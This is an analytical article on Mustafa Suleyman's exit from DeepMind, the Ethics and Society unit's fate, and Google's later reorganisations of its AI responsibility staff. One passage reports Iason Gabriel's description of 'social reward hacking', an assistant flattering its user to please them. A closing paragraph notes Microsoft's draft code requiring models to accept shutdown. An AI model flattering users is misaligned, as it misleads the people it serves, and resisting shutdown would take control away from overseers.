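Some people who worked with him remained loyal. Eileen Burbidge, who had served on the health panel, told CNBC that companies must always take claims of bullying seriously and that she was glad he had apologised. She said she had always been "a big fan" and still was. Mallaby reports that some colleagues thought Suleyman behaved much as other founders do. This may well be true, and it would be relevant to whether DeepMind treated him more harshly than another company would have treated a similar executive. But it does little to answer the people who complained, because staff can be mistreated in ways that are common among founders.

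### How well do the other explanations hold up?

The complaints are the only explanation the companies have tied to a change in his job. The other explanations may still have affected the outcome, and some fit the dates better than others.

The loss of the health business is the best of these explanations. When Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over the Streams team, Suleyman gave up day-to-day management of the group of about 100 people he had built. He kept only a seat on Google Health's strategy board and an advisory role. His hopes for energy projects had also stalled, since talks with National Grid, which runs much of Britain's electricity network, ended without a deal. These setbacks left him with a smaller job and probably made it easier for DeepMind to do without him. But he still led the Applied division in August 2019, and a reorganisation does not explain why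 an outside lawyer was involved.

Shead pointed to money. When Google bought DeepMind, it promised the founders further payments that depended on the company's performance, and the period for earning them ended in March 2019. Suleyman had owned about 5% of the shares at the time of the sale. After March, leaving would cost him less. His leave began only a few months later, which suggests a connection, but Shead offers no evidence that the payments affected his decision, and the terms of the leave had him returning to DeepMind.

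Suleyman probably did not leave in protest at Google's refusal to give up control of DeepMind. The strongest evidence against this is that he went to work on AI policy at Google, which someone who resigned because Google had too much power over AI would be unlikely to do. He may have been frustrated that Project Mario had stalled in 2018, but the talks continued after he left DeepMind, so their final collapse cannot have caused his exit.

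Suleyman's relationship with Hassabis may also have contributed to his exit. A person with knowledge of the relationship told the New York Times that Suleyman privately felt Hassabis had stabbed him in the back. This account is second-hand, and it describes Suleyman's feelings about the outcome rather than Hassabis's actions. The two had known each other since Suleyman was at school, but as chief executive Hassabis could hardly have ignored formal complaints about him. The inquiry could equally have caused the strain between them. Nobody has shown that Hassabis used the complaints to remove a rival, though a weaker relationship may have left Suleyman with less protection than a co-founder would normally have.

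Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, but he also reports Suleyman's version of events. The two men have been more or less civil in public. Hassabis told the New York Times that most of what Suleyman knew about AI came from "working with me over all these years". Suleyman was more generous, calling Hassabis a great scientist and "truly exceptional" in comments about his competitors that Fortune (2025) reported.

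### The job at Google

Suleyman started at Google in January 2020 as vice president of AI product management and AI policy. Tech Brew called this a promotion and noted that it put him two steps below Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The publication contrasted his treatment with Google's "swift termination" of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team and published research critical of the company's direction on large language models.

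Suleyman's move to Google was a promotion in rank, but it left him with much less authority over people. He had run a division at DeepMind, whereas the joint statement described him at Google as an "individual contributor", a term technology companies use for employees who do not manage others. Mallaby writes that Suleyman had no staff to manage, and two people told the New York Times that Google did not allow him to manage any. The companies also used the phrase "not managing large teams", which could mean that he managed a small one, but the other evidence suggests he managed none.

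Google credited him with "valued contributions on AI policy and regulation" but named none. His most concrete known responsibility was a seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, an internal body that Bloomberg, as quoted by Tech Brew, called the Google AI ethics board "with actual power". Tech Brew describes him as gaining the seat after his leave, but Turner and Bergen had already reported in August 2019 that he served on a small internal group that vetted particular projects. That group was formed after the uproar over Google's Pentagon contract. If it was the same body, he kept his seat through the inquiry, and Google still trusted his judgment on ethics when it no longer trusted him to manage staff. There is no public record of how he voted or what he advised.

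He also worked on products. Hoffman mentioned his work on large-scale models at Google, and Suleyman later said he was frustrated that the company would not release LaMDA, its conversational language model. In a podcast interview quoted by Windows Central, he called it "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". He had left Google by the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, although ITPro's report on the same interview places him there at the time. His complaint is slightly at odds with his earlier advice that companies should study how people might misuse a product before releasing it, but he may have thought Google had already done enough of this.

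He told CNBC in September 2020 that he was dividing his time between London and California and "enjoying life", but a friend later told the New York Times that he disliked the job. A source told CNBC that some of Google's more technical staff saw him as an impostor because he had no technical training.

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 to advise young companies and invest in AI as a venture partner at Greylock. Advanced Television's *DeepMind founder leaves Google* (2022) still attributed his leave from DeepMind to controversy over his projects, a year after Google and DeepMind had confirmed the inquiry. Within months he had co-founded an AI company, Inflection AI, where he could manage people again.

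## What did his departure mean for the unit?

DeepMind Ethics and Society continued after Suleyman left the company. DeepMind still linked to a page about the unit in March 2022, more than two years after he went to Google. It also still employed ethicists in 2026, but whether they belonged to the same unit is much less clear. The public evidence is mostly staff biographies, job adverts and old web links, many of them undated, and it does not show when the unit changed or who decided to change it.

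### The unit's name, leaders and staff

The unit probably did not end when Suleyman left, though one source could give that impression. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in a directory of technology projects, marks the unit as "put to rest" and links to a copy of its web page from 1 August 2019, about three weeks before the news of his leave. But the entry gives the wrong founding year, 2018, and its label may only mean that the old link had stopped working. DeepMind's *Fair for all* (2022), the notes to an episode of the company's podcast, links to a page on Ethics and Society at a different address.

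In August 2019 the unit's page was in the applied work section of DeepMind's website, and by 2022 it was in the section about the company. Suleyman ran the Applied division, so the earlier location is slight evidence that the unit belonged to his side of DeepMind, though a website's layout does not always match the company's structure. If he did oversee the unit, somebody else must have taken it over after his leave began, but it is unclear who.

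Harding stayed for about two years after that. She was DeepMind's global head of policy from 2016 to 2021, according to WSB's *Verity Harding*, a speakers' agency profile, and then moved to the University of Cambridge, where she was formally on secondment from DeepMind for a time. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding* describes her old Policy and Partnerships team as "a research and engagement unit she founded" to explore the real-world impacts of AI. Quartz had used the same phrase, "real-world impacts", for Ethics and Society in 2017, and the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding* credits her with co-founding DeepMind's research and ethics unit that year.

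So DeepMind may have renamed the unit or folded it into a larger policy team. The second seems more likely, because the old name survived. The Social Science Research Council's undated profile *William Isaac* places Isaac, who researches AI's effects on society, in DeepMind's "Ethics and Society Team". He was also a guest on the 2022 podcast episode. According to the OECD's *Jennifer Bernal*, also undated, Bernal worked on media and intellectual property policy at Google before becoming acting head of Policy and Partnerships. She was probably Harding's successor. If the ethicists did work in this team, they already shared a manager with the people who dealt with governments.

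It is unclear when Legassick left or changed jobs, whether the unit ever grew from eight staff to the planned 25, and how long the Fellows went on advising it. One of the Fellows, James Manyika, had become a Google executive by 2023, so he can hardly have counted as an outside adviser after that.

Two undated DeepMind job adverts give a better idea of the work. *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society* sought someone to work with the company's life sciences teams, write ethical guidelines for them, and find and implement ways to reduce risks. It describes a team that worked across the organisation. *Ethics Research Scientist* advertised a job on the "Ethics Research Team", which published research, ran ethics training, wrote case studies mainly for internal use and supported the company's review processes. It is unclear whether this team was part of Ethics and Society or replaced it.

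The adverts describe ethicists who worked more closely with DeepMind's projects than the launch coverage had suggested, though the change may have begun before Suleyman left. The ethicists could recommend changes to a project, but neither advert mentions any power to stop one.

By 2026 Helen King was setting DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI, according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a summary of a Guardian profile. King compared the job to making a knife. The maker cannot control how people use it, but can cover the blade and warn them. This is a more modest aim than Suleyman's in 2018, when he wanted the public to have a direct part in decisions about technology, because the maker in King's comparison still decides what to make.

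### Iason Gabriel's work

The best evidence of continuity is Iason Gabriel, the philosopher in the Guardian's profile. Baird (2026), in *There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?*, writes that Gabriel was a 33-year-old Oxford academic who had also done crisis work for the United Nations in Sudan and Lebanon when a friend told him to apply to DeepMind. He joined in August 2017, two months before the unit's launch, according to *Iason Gabriel* on the profile site me.sh. The site is a weak source, but the year agrees with Baird's. It also lists him as the leader of a team called Humanity, Ethics and Alignment.

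Gabriel probably belonged to Ethics and Society. MINT Research's *Iason Gabriel* places him in the Ethics Research Team and Google Workspace places him in "DeepMind's ethics team", but neither names the 2017 unit. His early writing fits the unit's programme. In an article excerpted in DeLong's *Should-Read* (2018), Gabriel argued that software often extends old discrimination into new areas, for example when job search tools show better-paid jobs to men. He also called it a serious mistake to think that technology is neutral, and the unit's launch post and Suleyman's essays started from the same view.

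Gabriel's best-known paper came out in 2020, after Suleyman had left. At the time, most people who worried about AI feared either that a future superintelligence would escape human control or that AI was already causing harm, such as through biased facial recognition. Gabriel tried to connect these concerns. He argued that it is hard to make a machine follow a set of values, and harder still to choose the values when people disagree deeply about them. The unit had put both concerns on its agenda in 2017, so the paper is the sort of work its founders had hoped for, whichever team he was in when he wrote it.

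Gabriel and his team later produced a 267-page report on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Its main idea is that an assistant must do more than obey instructions, because alignment involves the user, the developer and society as well as the AI. An assistant that learns to please its user may just flatter them, a failure Gabriel calls "social reward hacking". The user may be happy with such an assistant, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether it is behaving well.

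TNW also cites the Guardian's finding that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work. This is the clearest known case of a DeepMind ethicist affecting a product. It is unclear how much his work contributed, and Google also had commercial and legal reasons to avoid models that pass themselves off as human. Still, he had some influence on products without any known formal power over them.

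### Three reorganisations

DeepMind changed more than its ethics team did. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that they needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution", and promised to develop AI safely and responsibly. He named the leaders of products and research but no head of ethics. He also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the new lab's research. He, Legg and three other executives were to choose its members from within the merged organisations, although DeepMind's founders had begun asking Google for outside oversight eight years earlier.

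A year later, in April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's Responsible AI teams would join the lab to work closer to the people developing the models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group, which was doing more testing. The Responsible AI teams' move probably gave the lab more people working on responsible AI, but it makes the 2017 unit harder to trace, since later teams could include staff who had never worked at the old DeepMind.

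In August 2026 Google told staff that a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing the internal email that announced it. The team tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studied how chatbots affect users psychologically.

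Some of its members objected, fearing that they would lose their independence. They also feared that they would no longer see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, were working on, and so might not know which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google denied that its safety work would suffer, telling the Journal that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

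Google's reply does not really answer the staff's worry about access. They feared being too far from the people who build the models, and Google answered that they would be closer to other responsibility teams. Pichai's reasoning in 2024 supports the staff, since he had moved people into DeepMind to put them near the models. Their point about independence is less clear-cut. Testers who work inside a lab are not very independent of it, and some distance from the developers might make it easier to report bad news. But a department that lobbies governments has its own interest in what the tests find.

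The move came just after Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, and Hassabis now advises on strategy, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Axios reported that the latest Gemini model was months behind schedule and that several top researchers had left for competitors. A company in that position has strong reasons to simplify its structure, whatever it thinks of its safety staff.

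None of this shows that the 90 people were the 2017 unit under a new name. Some may have come from it, but others probably came from Google Research or joined later. It is also unclear whether Gabriel's team was part of the move.

### Did the unit lose its protector?

Suleyman was the founder most closely associated with the unit, and after he left, nobody of his rank was as publicly committed to it. The health panel is a worrying precedent because it closed within months of his losing day-to-day control of the health business. On this reading, DeepMind's ethics bodies depended on him personally, and the unit was bound to fade without him.

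The dates do not fit this argument very well. Harding kept her job for about two years, the unit's name lasted at least as long, and Gabriel did his best-known work after Suleyman had left. If the unit lost its separate identity around 2021, Harding's departure and the end of Project Mario that April are closer to that date than Suleyman's leave. There is also no known case of him protecting the unit from anything, such as a budget cut or an order to drop a piece of research. He may have done so in private, but the argument needs at least one example.

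Suleyman's departure was a greater loss to the unit because it had little, if any, formal power over products. An ethicist who cannot block a project depends on somebody senior taking the objection seriously. Suleyman was a founder who ran a division, and could, at least in principle, have delayed one of its products on the unit's advice. A more sceptical reading, that his exit hardly mattered because the unit had never had any power over products, is mostly right about its formal position but underrates the help a founder could give it.

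His departure therefore probably reduced the unit's access to the company's leaders but left its research largely intact. The later reorganisations seem to have mattered more for ethics staff at DeepMind. Google could carry them out because it had kept full control of the lab, which it would have had even if Suleyman had stayed.

### The founders' later verdict

By 2024 and 2025, Hassabis and Suleyman both saw the governance talks with Google as futile. Suleyman had been less harsh when he left Google in early 2022. He doubted then that DeepMind's experiments had succeeded, but still thought such experiments were essential.

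They have a good case. The founders spent years negotiating with a parent company that could simply wait, and by Singh's account all they got was a review board of mostly Google executives. But they are not neutral judges. When they gave this verdict, each was running AI development at one of the largest technology companies, and a board with real outside members would have limited their own freedom too.

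The failure of these talks does not show that all such talks must fail. The two sides had reached a term sheet by early 2018, which suggests Alphabet took the idea seriously for a while. The founders were also in a weak bargaining position because they had already sold the company. Their best chance had come before the sale, but they did not secure a board that Google could not later neglect. One could just as well conclude that founders should settle these terms in detail before they sell.

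Outside scrutiny also had some effect where DeepMind allowed it. The health panel could not give orders, but it published criticism that the company would rather have avoided. In 2026, the responsibility staff who objected to their transfer could appeal only to managers at the company that had ordered it. A board with independent members might have sided with Google, but staff could at least have appealed to someone other than those managers.

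Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI work, which emphasizes controlling the models themselves. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. At DeepMind, Suleyman had also wanted outsiders to have some control over the company.
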